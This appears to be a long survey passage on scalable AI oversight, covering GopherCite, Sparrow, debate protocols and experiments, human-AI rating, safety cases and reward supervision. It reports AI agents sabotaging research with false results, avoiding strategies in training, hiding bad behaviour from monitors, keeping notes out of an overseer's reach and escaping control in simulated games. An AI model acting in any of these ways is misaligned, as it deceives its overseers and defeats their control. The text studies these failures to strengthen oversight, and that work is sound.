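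An answer supported by a quotation can still be false, because the web page may be wrong or may describe a fictional world. GopherCite was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The reward model also received only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so it could not detect what had been left out. For example, a system trained this way to answer questions about a house survey could quote a reassuring sentence about the roof and omit the damp. Menick and colleagues suggested that debate might help by rewarding quotations that do not mislead.

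### Sparrow's separate rules

Later in 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and quote what it found, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a reward model that estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation. They then trained Sparrow using both this model and a second reward model that predicted which replies people would prefer.

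Asking about specific rules made the raters more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. But the rules missed some harms. When raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that no rule covered.

In 8% of these conversations, Sparrow broke the rule that raters were targeting. Training did not help with some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers suspected that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a bad answer. To protect the raters' well-being, they had also collected less data on some rules.

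Some faults show up only across many conversations. A chatbot that rarely mentions women when asked about notable scientists breaks no rule in any one reply. Training raised the model's score on one test of gender stereotypes from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means the model always favours the stereotype.

Sparrow also wrote racist poems, even though its rules applied to poetry as much as to factual answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that developers generally have to change the data or the algorithm when they move a model into a dramatically new domain.

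Glaese and colleagues also chose conversation as Sparrow's task because they expected people to need conversation to supervise AI systems. In one exchange, a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, and a second pointed out that it had not. A third noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male", which might imply that it had a gender. If the system's designers needed a discussion to judge one short exchange, ordinary raters probably would too. The researchers hoped that AI systems would eventually supply such corrections, including through debate.

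### A debate the honest side can afford

The 2018 theory of debate required little work from the judge, but it could require the honest debater to take exponentially many steps. For a problem of size 100, that might mean $2^{100}$ steps, which no real system could complete. The theory also did not explain how to stop a dishonest debater from claiming very unlikely random outcomes, such as a hundred heads in a row.

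Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed new debate rules. The honest debater must be able to win with not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The judge should need only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the solution is.

Suppose Alice drafts a long contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions. In the simplest version of the game, she writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. Bob can find any mistake by doing the work himself, so the person might settle a dispute over 100,000 steps by checking one.

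People do not always agree about a step, so a second version has Alice state the probability $\hat{p}$ that a person would say yes. The debaters then decide the outcome with a joint random draw. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's, and they keep only the fractional part of the sum:

$$z = (z_A + z_B) \bmod 1$$

The answer is yes if $z \le \hat{p}$. If Alice supplies 0.6 and Bob 0.7, then $z = 0.3$, so the answer for a step with $\hat{p} = 0.75$ is yes. If one debater chooses at random, the other cannot bias the result, so Alice can no longer claim a hundred heads in a row.

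Bob can still dispute the probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disagrees, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version needs the final answer to be fairly insensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice shifts each of 1,000 probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point. Checking any one of them would be unlikely to expose her, but together the shifts could change the conclusion. The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures this sensitivity. Even with $K = 1$, the formula in the paper gives

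$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

judgments for one dispute. The theorem is about how the cost grows, and a practical version could use a looser test, but "constant" here does not mean cheap.

The honest debater must also be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. This requirement avoids the obfuscated arguments problem by excluding cases where an expert knows the answer from experience but cannot explain why. The debaters must predict human judgments very accurately too. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the theory defines correctness by those judgments. If people consistently overlook a certain kind of mistake, the debate will not catch it.

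Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open the problem of weakening their assumptions. A later method, prover–estimator debate, directly addresses obfuscated arguments, while *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar guarantees when one AI system argues alone instead of two competing.

### Weak models judging strong ones

Most earlier experiments on debate between language models had given the debaters a text that the judge could not read. But a future overseer may see everything an AI system sees and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, and every question had two possible answers.

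Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models, the weakest of which was Gemma 7B. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They also had each judge answer without help.

| Questions | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
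|---|---|---|
| About an article that only the debaters could read | Better | Better, except with Gemma 7B, which did about the same |
| On mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with no hidden text | Better | Slightly better with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini Pro 1.0, worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| With images, judged only by Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | No clear difference |

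Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline, and debate clearly beat it only when the debaters had an article to quote from. Even then, judges did better when they read the article themselves.

Without a hidden article, the only improvement was with GPT-3.5, with a p-value of 0.037. If debate made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. But the researchers tested four judges. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

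Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the cause was a logical error by the judge, often made after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the liar's argument. Three rounds of debate were not measurably better than one, and stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate.

The most encouraging result was that, when the AI could choose which answer to defend, judges caught far more of its wrong choices if a second AI argued back, though they also rejected more of its right ones. A consultant, which argued alone, convinced judges equally well whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge catches mistakes. On the questions with no hidden text, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be 84% accurate without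 catching a single mistake, and training on that judge's verdicts would reinforce every one.

The researchers did not train any models on these verdicts, so the experiment could not show whether debate would teach a model to be honest. The judges also had no special practice at judging debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) later examined whether debate gives better training labels and concluded that it does.

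AI judges may also be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% afterwards, while weaker AI judges did not improve. The experiment had no separate group that answered without a debate, so the 41% reflects what the judges already believed about the general topic. Even after a debate, the human judges were wrong too often to be reliable.

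### One defence among several

DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023 to become Google DeepMind. In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which set out the company's approach to AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Amplified oversight was their name for using AI to bring human evaluation close to what a person with full understanding would say. This turned Bostrom's idealized judge from a hypothetical into a standard for developers to work toward.

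By 2026, recursive reward modeling had gone from DeepMind's main proposal to one of several methods for amplified oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it alongside debate, amplification, AI critics and Constitutional AI.

Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong. Amplified oversight belongs to the first of two lines of defence against misalignment, which aims to train a model that does not do this. Developers improve their oversight, use it to train the model, and work out which situations the training has to cover for the model to behave well in others. Sparrow's poems are a small example of what can happen when training covers too few situations.

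In the second line, developers assume that training may have failed. They treat the AI as an untrusted insider, monitor what it does and restrict what it can access. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's alarms as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Shah and colleagues plan only for the next few increases in scale and leave superintelligence for later, whereas Christiano wanted methods that would work at any level of capability. They think powerful AI could arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can add to current training quickly. They also expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps, which would let researchers find and fix problems as they arise. That is a reasonable way to plan, but failures of oversight are harder to find than most because the people checking for them may have been fooled.

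### Combining human and AI raters

If people and AI make different mistakes, an overseer might do better by using both. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on checking facts in AI-written text, a task people already find hard. They combined human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI was, and the combined ratings were more accurate than either alone.

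Suppose an AI rater is confident about 80% of claims and right about 90% of those, but right about only 60% of the rest. A person is right 75% of the time on both kinds. The AI alone scores 84%. If the person rates the claims that the AI is unsure about, the combined accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.87$$

so the person improves the result despite being less accurate overall.

Jain and colleagues also gave the human raters an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They were better at judging how much to trust it when it showed only search results and evidence. GopherCite had likewise given raters a quotation to check, but alongside an answer that the model was trained to get them to accept.

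Combining ratings helped less on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), it improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even choosing perfectly between their answers could have added no more than 8.9 points.

In June 2026 Jain left Google DeepMind to found a non-profit to work on combining human and AI oversight. "Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety", which appeared that October, builds on his study and the May follow-up. It notes that complementarity requires people and AI to make different mistakes and overseers to have a way to exploit the difference. In the May study, people could have corrected far more of the AI's mistakes than they did, but the method rarely identified when to use their answer.

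## Universities, the UK government and new nonprofits, 2022–2026

In Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments, debate clearly helped a judge only when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not read. University researchers had already run experiments in which the judge could not read the text, and these provide much of the evidence that debate can help people. Earlier, in 2022, Parrish, Bowman and colleagues had tested one-turn and then two-turn debates on hard reading-comprehension questions, but neither format helped people answer them.

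### Student debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran longer debates at New York University. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The questions, from the QuALITY dataset, were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Two debaters read the story, then one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge could not read the story, and general knowledge was almost no help because it was fiction. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of software-checked quotations, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of the story per round.

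After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability for the right answer and $t$ is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. A judge who takes three extra rounds and ends up 90% sure scores about −0.3 if right and −3.5 if wrong, so it pays to admit doubt.

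The researchers compared debate with consultancy, and ran both with human experts and with GPT-4.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy after debate | Judge's accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human experts, debate did better than consultancy by ten points, a gap that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed in between. Judges' scores also favoured debate, averaging −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer three times out of four, but they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping, because long sessions and some judges' confidence in wrong answers lowered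 the scores.

Consultancy failed mainly because a dishonest expert could leave out the passage that would have exposed the lie. This happened in 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage.

Students acting as consultants for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. GPT-4 also repeated quotations it had already used and seldom replied to its opponent's points. Michael and colleagues expected consultancy to get worse, and debate better, as AI systems became more skilled. Their evidence for this trend was a comparison between people and one language model, which differ in many ways besides skill.

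The debates that judges got wrong also suggest room for improvement. In 46% of them, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. In a third, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, leaving the debaters no chance to respond. Judges were also overconfident, which was harder to explain. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

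### More persuasive models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the students with language models. The work was led from University College London and used the same kind of stories, with checked quotations. Debates lasted three rounds. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a model that could not see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

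| Judge | Alone | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate with AI debaters now had a clear advantage, unlike in the New York study. Picking the best of 16 arguments probably helped, though the two studies also used different versions of GPT-4 and different rules.

The researchers then varied how persuasive the experts were. A developer can measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers, by counting how often judges side with a model. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

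Some invented figures show how this can happen in consultancy. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 85% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

$$\frac{0.85 + (1 - 0.30)}{2} = 77.5\%$$

If practice raises the two rates to 90% and 45%, the judge approves of the consultant more often but is right only 72.5% of the time. A developer who trains a single model to win approval, as in RLHF, could cause the same problem without noticing.

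Radhakrishnan's experiments at Anthropic had found no strong link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy, so Khan and colleagues' result was encouraging for debate. But they improved their debaters by selecting and revising arguments, not by training them to win. Training could produce dishonest tactics that would not appear when selecting among 16 arguments.

Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Their confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy, though. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly.

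The experiment relied on the quotation checker. Without it, Khan and colleagues wrote, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. They also noted that earlier training had inclined the models towards honesty, so the result might not hold for deceptive models.

### What the hidden text can show

Debaters who have read a story can help a judge by finding the relevant passage and by exposing each other's bad reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding passages.

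That would still help the raters in the house-survey example, who had no time to read sixty pages, because an opposing AI could have quoted the sentence about damp. But it would not help an overseer who has read everything and cannot follow the reasoning, which is the harder problem. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make the related complaint that researchers cannot apply the existing debate experiments to other oversight methods, and that the field lacks a systematic way to compare them.

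The judges in New York also had no prior opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test on people who already had views about COVID-19. Both those with mainstream beliefs and sceptics made more accurate judgments with debate than with consultancy. Among those with mainstream beliefs who were wrong before and after a session, confidence in their mistakes rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that judges who start out less confident gain more from a debate.

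### Judges who trust the machine

Consultancy is an unrealistic comparison in one respect, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time, whereas people who use a good AI system know that it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied how this knowledge affects a judge.

Recchia and colleagues first re-examined the 2022 sandwiching experiment at Anthropic, in which people working with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants did best when they did not talk to the assistant. Those who answered correctly took 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. The researchers suggested that many participants had answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

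A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the others. Alone, they would score about 57%, which is what they did score. The assistant also scored 57%. If it was equally accurate on the questions they did not know, deferring to it would give

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 75\%$$

which matches the result for people working with the assistant. Nobody in this calculation catches a single mistake by the AI. As the AI comes to know everything the person knows, the benefit disappears.

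The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, since people may talk longer about questions they find hard. The explanation also does not fit the results for questions about stories, which participants could not have answered from what they already knew. On those questions, the researchers found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers were asked to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

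The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could have done at least as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39% of the listed questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support. One participant wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided" on a legal question.

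This is a serious problem for any method that lets overseers see the AI's answer before they judge it. Still, neither method that Recchia and colleagues tested was a full debate. In an earlier trial with a weaker model, participants who were shown a single prepared argument for each answer scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. Recchia later co-authored a study of debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

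### Measuring the gap between overseer and AI

All these experiments test one pairing of judge and AI, but a developer also needs to know what will happen as the AI pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a guard and a usually more capable opponent that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, as in chess, for its skill at its own side of the game. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard wins with probability

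$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. A model's skill at a game stays flat until it is capable enough to play, then rises with its general ability, and levels off once it plays perfectly. The slopes differ between games. In debates on a set of common misconceptions, for example, more capable models made better judges but were no better at misleading them.

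The researchers also calculated the chance that every step succeeds when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, as in Christiano's bootstrapping. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best chain had a 51.7% chance of success in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games: finding a hidden traitor, detecting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated escape. A debate judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so the 51.7% is less impressive than it looks. Engels and colleagues treated the steps as independent and told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, so their results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a forecast of risk.

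### A safety case based on debate

Irving, one of debate's inventors, left DeepMind and became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Its alignment team worked out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. In 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs was a sketch because much of the evidence did not yet exist.

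They considered an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues to train it while it works. The argument that it will not do serious harm depends on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once it is at work.
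4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

For the first claim, the researchers asked for guarantees that the agent explores enough, as well as a high score. An agent might deliberately avoid trying some strategies during training, and training cannot reward strategies that the agent never tries. Continued training supports the third claim, because an agent that starts to lie begins to lose debates, and training then pushes it back towards honesty.

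The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. Suppose the agent answers 10,000 questions and is honest on 99% of them. A company can probably survive 100 false answers scattered at random through its research, but it might not survive 100 false answers about whether the next model is safe. A low error rate is therefore not enough if the agent can choose where to make its errors. The argument also does not suit work in which one wrong answer would be a disaster.

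Honesty may also be too narrow a goal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest and follow the rules of their task and still reveal information in the transcript that they should not.

### Prover–estimator debate

The second claim, that good debaters are honest, faced the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had stopped OpenAI's trials in 2020. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, who had earlier devised doubly-efficient debate, proposed rules that don't require the honest side to find the faulty step in the opponent's argument.

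One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way until they reach one that a person can check.

Suppose Alice, the prover, offers an argument with 100 steps. One step is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the old rules Bob had to name the false step, and a guess would be right 1% of the time. Now he can say that each step is 99% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs every step and the judge treats them as independent, Bob's numbers give it a probability of

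$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

so Alice has not established it.

To recover, she must show that one of Bob's numbers is wrong. In a simplified version of the scoring, she picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Her expected gain is

$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

Alice also gains nothing by saying that 99% is too high. She could gain only if she knew something about the steps that Bob did not, and the trick worked because nobody knew where the fault was.

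But the new rules also make an honest prover's task harder. Suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are true and Bob is dishonest. He can still give each step a probability of 99%, which again reduces the conclusion to 37%, and Alice gains only 0.01 by correcting him on any single step. The method therefore needs a stability assumption, which is that an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An argument that needs only 60 of 100 observations to be correct would meet this condition, but a long proof that depends on every line would not.

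*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* summarizes the result as showing that, under such assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. This is real progress on obfuscated arguments, but it leaves open how many important questions have stable arguments, which mathematics cannot settle. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that people could trust debate on arguments that would survive a few mistakes. The new rules make this idea precise and come with a proof, but they do not extend it to fragile arguments.

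### The Alignment Project and outside theorists

The alignment team also paid other researchers to work on such problems. Its grant programme, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities that included Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Its funding eventually reached £30 million, according to the founders of Resolution, a non-profit that grew partly out of the team.

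The institute required theorists to use proof methods that "relativize", meaning that they still work when the computation consults a black box. The team held that only such methods are relevant to AI safety, because a person's judgment is a black box that nobody can write out as a circuit. Computer scientists have many methods by which a weak computer can check a strong one's work, but the best known require access to every detail of the computation. Several of the most famous results in the field do not relativize, although debate does.

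Debate has a different weakness because its guarantees assume that one of the two AI systems argues for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues removed this assumption in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). Their method needs only one AI system, which may be dishonest. It builds on work earlier that year by Chen, Kalai and Xi, whose methods also did not need a truthful AI but required more work from the checker.

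In one of their examples, a developer trains an AI to decide which laws a company has broken, based on hundreds of pages of records. Suppose the decision depends on 100,000 small judgments that a person could make. The method has three parts:

1. The AI writes down what it says each small judgment would be.
2. It proves that its final answer follows from this list. The proof has a special form that lets the overseer check it by reading a few entries.
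3. A person makes some of the judgments independently, chosen at random, and compares them with the list.

The third part works only if the final answer is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a certain share of the judgments changed. Say that share is 10%. If the AI's final answer is wrong, more than 10,000 entries on its list must be false, and the chance that 50 random checks miss all of them is at most

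$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

Because the overseer never reads the whole list, a dishonest AI could wait to see which entries the overseer asks about and make up each reply to fit its earlier ones. To prevent this, the overseer saves a copy of the AI just after it finishes the list and restores that copy before each question, so the AI has no memory of the other questions. Cross-examination in OpenAI's debate trials had used a saved copy of a debater for much the same reason.

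Other proof systems usually prevent such cheating with cryptography. Guan and colleagues preferred to avoid it, partly because AI is putting its unproven assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results that are still under review. If correct, these results would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve, and lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

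They tested the method with a program that recognizes handwritten digits from six pixels, modelled on the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The largest computation called this program about 67 million times. The overseer needed to call it only about 76 times to check the answer, and the chance of accepting a wrong answer was less than one in a trillion. Checking was faster than redoing the work only for computations with more than about seven million calls, and for the largest it took an eighth as long.

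Rewinding fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the overseer does not also rewind. Many AI agents can write files or use the internet, so an overseer would have to cut them off from both while checking their work. A more basic limit is that the answer must be robust, meaning that it does not depend on a single judgment. In the house survey, one sentence in sixty pages mentioned the damp. If the question is whether the house has a serious defect, changing that one judgment changes the answer, and 50 random checks would almost certainly miss it. Like prover–estimator debate, the method suits questions whose answers rest on a large body of evidence.

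### Resolution

In 2026 Irving and other members of the government team joined researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn, to found Resolution. They launched it as Sequent and soon renamed it. The founders include Daniel Murfet, who had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus, and Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case.

They argue that AI companies mostly react to problems as they appear. Methods developed that way may work, but nobody can predict when they will stop working. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants reasons to believe that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations nobody can test. Irving and Amodei had disagreed on this question at OpenAI.

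The founders hope to prove that a training method such as debate would lead to safe behaviour under certain assumptions, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not expect to prove that a neural network itself is safe. They think no single line of research is likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once, including oversight, learning theory, game theory and ARC's heuristic arguments.

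The founders expect these lines of research to fill one another's gaps. For example, theorists can prove that the best strategy in debate is honest, but the proof is useless if training never finds that strategy. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018, and a theory of how networks learn might help to address it. The founders argue that separate organizations sharing ideas every six months would have only a few such exchanges before superintelligence arrived.

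Resolution also plans to have AI do much of the research. Its founders believe theory makes this safer, because proposed ideas have to hold up under both mathematical scrutiny and experiments. They admit that current models lack the judgment to choose good problems, and that some mistakes will be very hard to catch. They cite *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* and say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

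The plan requires an organization much larger than most in this field. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years, mainly in Berkeley, and set out to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, much of it to pay for running AI models. If the early work goes well, they hope to raise at least ten times as much. A few research directors, reporting to Irving, will choose their own topics and hire their own teams, to keep some of the independence of a small organization. The founders acknowledge that Resolution will make hiring harder for other organizations, because it will compete for scarce experienced researchers without training many beginners.

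They considered joining an AI company instead, which would have given them easier access to advanced models, but decided against it for two reasons. If their research finds only obstacles, they want to be free to say so loudly. They also think that safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and that urgent work there would distract them from their own research.

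Resolution may find it hard to stay independent. Its founders expect that some of the most capable models will not be widely available for long periods, and that companies may be unwilling or unable to share them with outsiders. They hope good security will help persuade the companies to share them. Resolution would then rely on those companies, which it wants to be free to criticize, for the models that do much of its research.

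## Reasoning models and automatically checked rewards, 2024–2026

From late 2024, AI companies made fast progress in mathematics and programming with a kind of training that often needs no judge. A model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and earns what researchers call a verifiable reward if its answer passes an automatic check. The check might compare the answer with a known one, run tests on a program, or verify a proof with a proof checker.

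The shift to reasoning models trained with automatically checked rewards began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed training method in January 2025. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had tried nearly the opposite approach, grading every step of a model's reasoning.

### Grading every step

Suppose a model has to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. A correct solution runs

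$$\frac{x}{3x-7} = \frac{2}{5}, \qquad 5x = 6x - 14, \qquad x = 14$$

Suppose the correct answer to an algebra problem is 14. A careless solution might include the incorrect equation $5x = 6x + 14$, then lose a minus sign and still arrive at 14. Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so it treats this solution the same as a correct one. Process supervision grades each step and rejects the careless solution at its first error. Ought had argued for process supervision in a 2022 essay.

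Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, including Irving, 2022) compared the two approaches at DeepMind, using school word problems. The last column of the table shows how often the model's reasoning contained a mistake when its answer was correct.

| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
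|---|---|---|
| A reward for correct final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Solutions written by people | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| A reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Solutions written by people, then a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The methods differed by less than four percentage points on final answers, but the model rewarded directly for final answers was much more likely to reach them by faulty reasoning. These figures are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would fall to 2.1% if two raters both had to find a mistake, and rise to 22.8% if one was enough.

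The step labels also contributed less than the last row suggests. When Uesato and colleagues started from the same human-written solutions but used a reward model trained on final answers, faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%. Surprisingly, that kind of reward model's outputs matched people's judgments of the steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warned that this might be specific to their dataset.

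*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger case for grading steps. The OpenAI team, which included Leike, Schulman and Sutskever, had people label about 800,000 steps in GPT-4's solutions to harder problems, including the fraction problem above. They then trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was right, and multiplied these chances to score the solution. A solution with three steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5 would score about 0.43.

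When this reward model chose the best of many solutions to each problem, GPT-4 got 78.2% of the test problems right. On recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9%, compared with 63.8% when the solutions were chosen by a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method they considered safer was also more accurate, which gave developers a reason to adopt it.

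However, the researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train GPT-4 against it, so GPT-4 could not learn to fool it. They also relied on known answers. Labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers mostly showed them convincing solutions with wrong final answers.

### Rewarding only the result

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12%. o1 did better with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI did not disclose how it calculated the reward.

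OpenAI said it wanted to avoid training a model's reasoning to comply with policies or please people. It hoped to read that reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users, and argued that this would work only if developers had not trained the reasoning in this way. Process supervision conflicts with this condition, since its purpose is to make models reason in ways that people endorse.

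DeepSeek gave more detail. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers described how they trained a first version of the model, R1-Zero:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same question, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program checks each answer. In mathematics it compares the answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests. The model also earns a reward for using the required format.
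3. The training algorithm compares the reward for each attempt, $r_i$, with the rewards for the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

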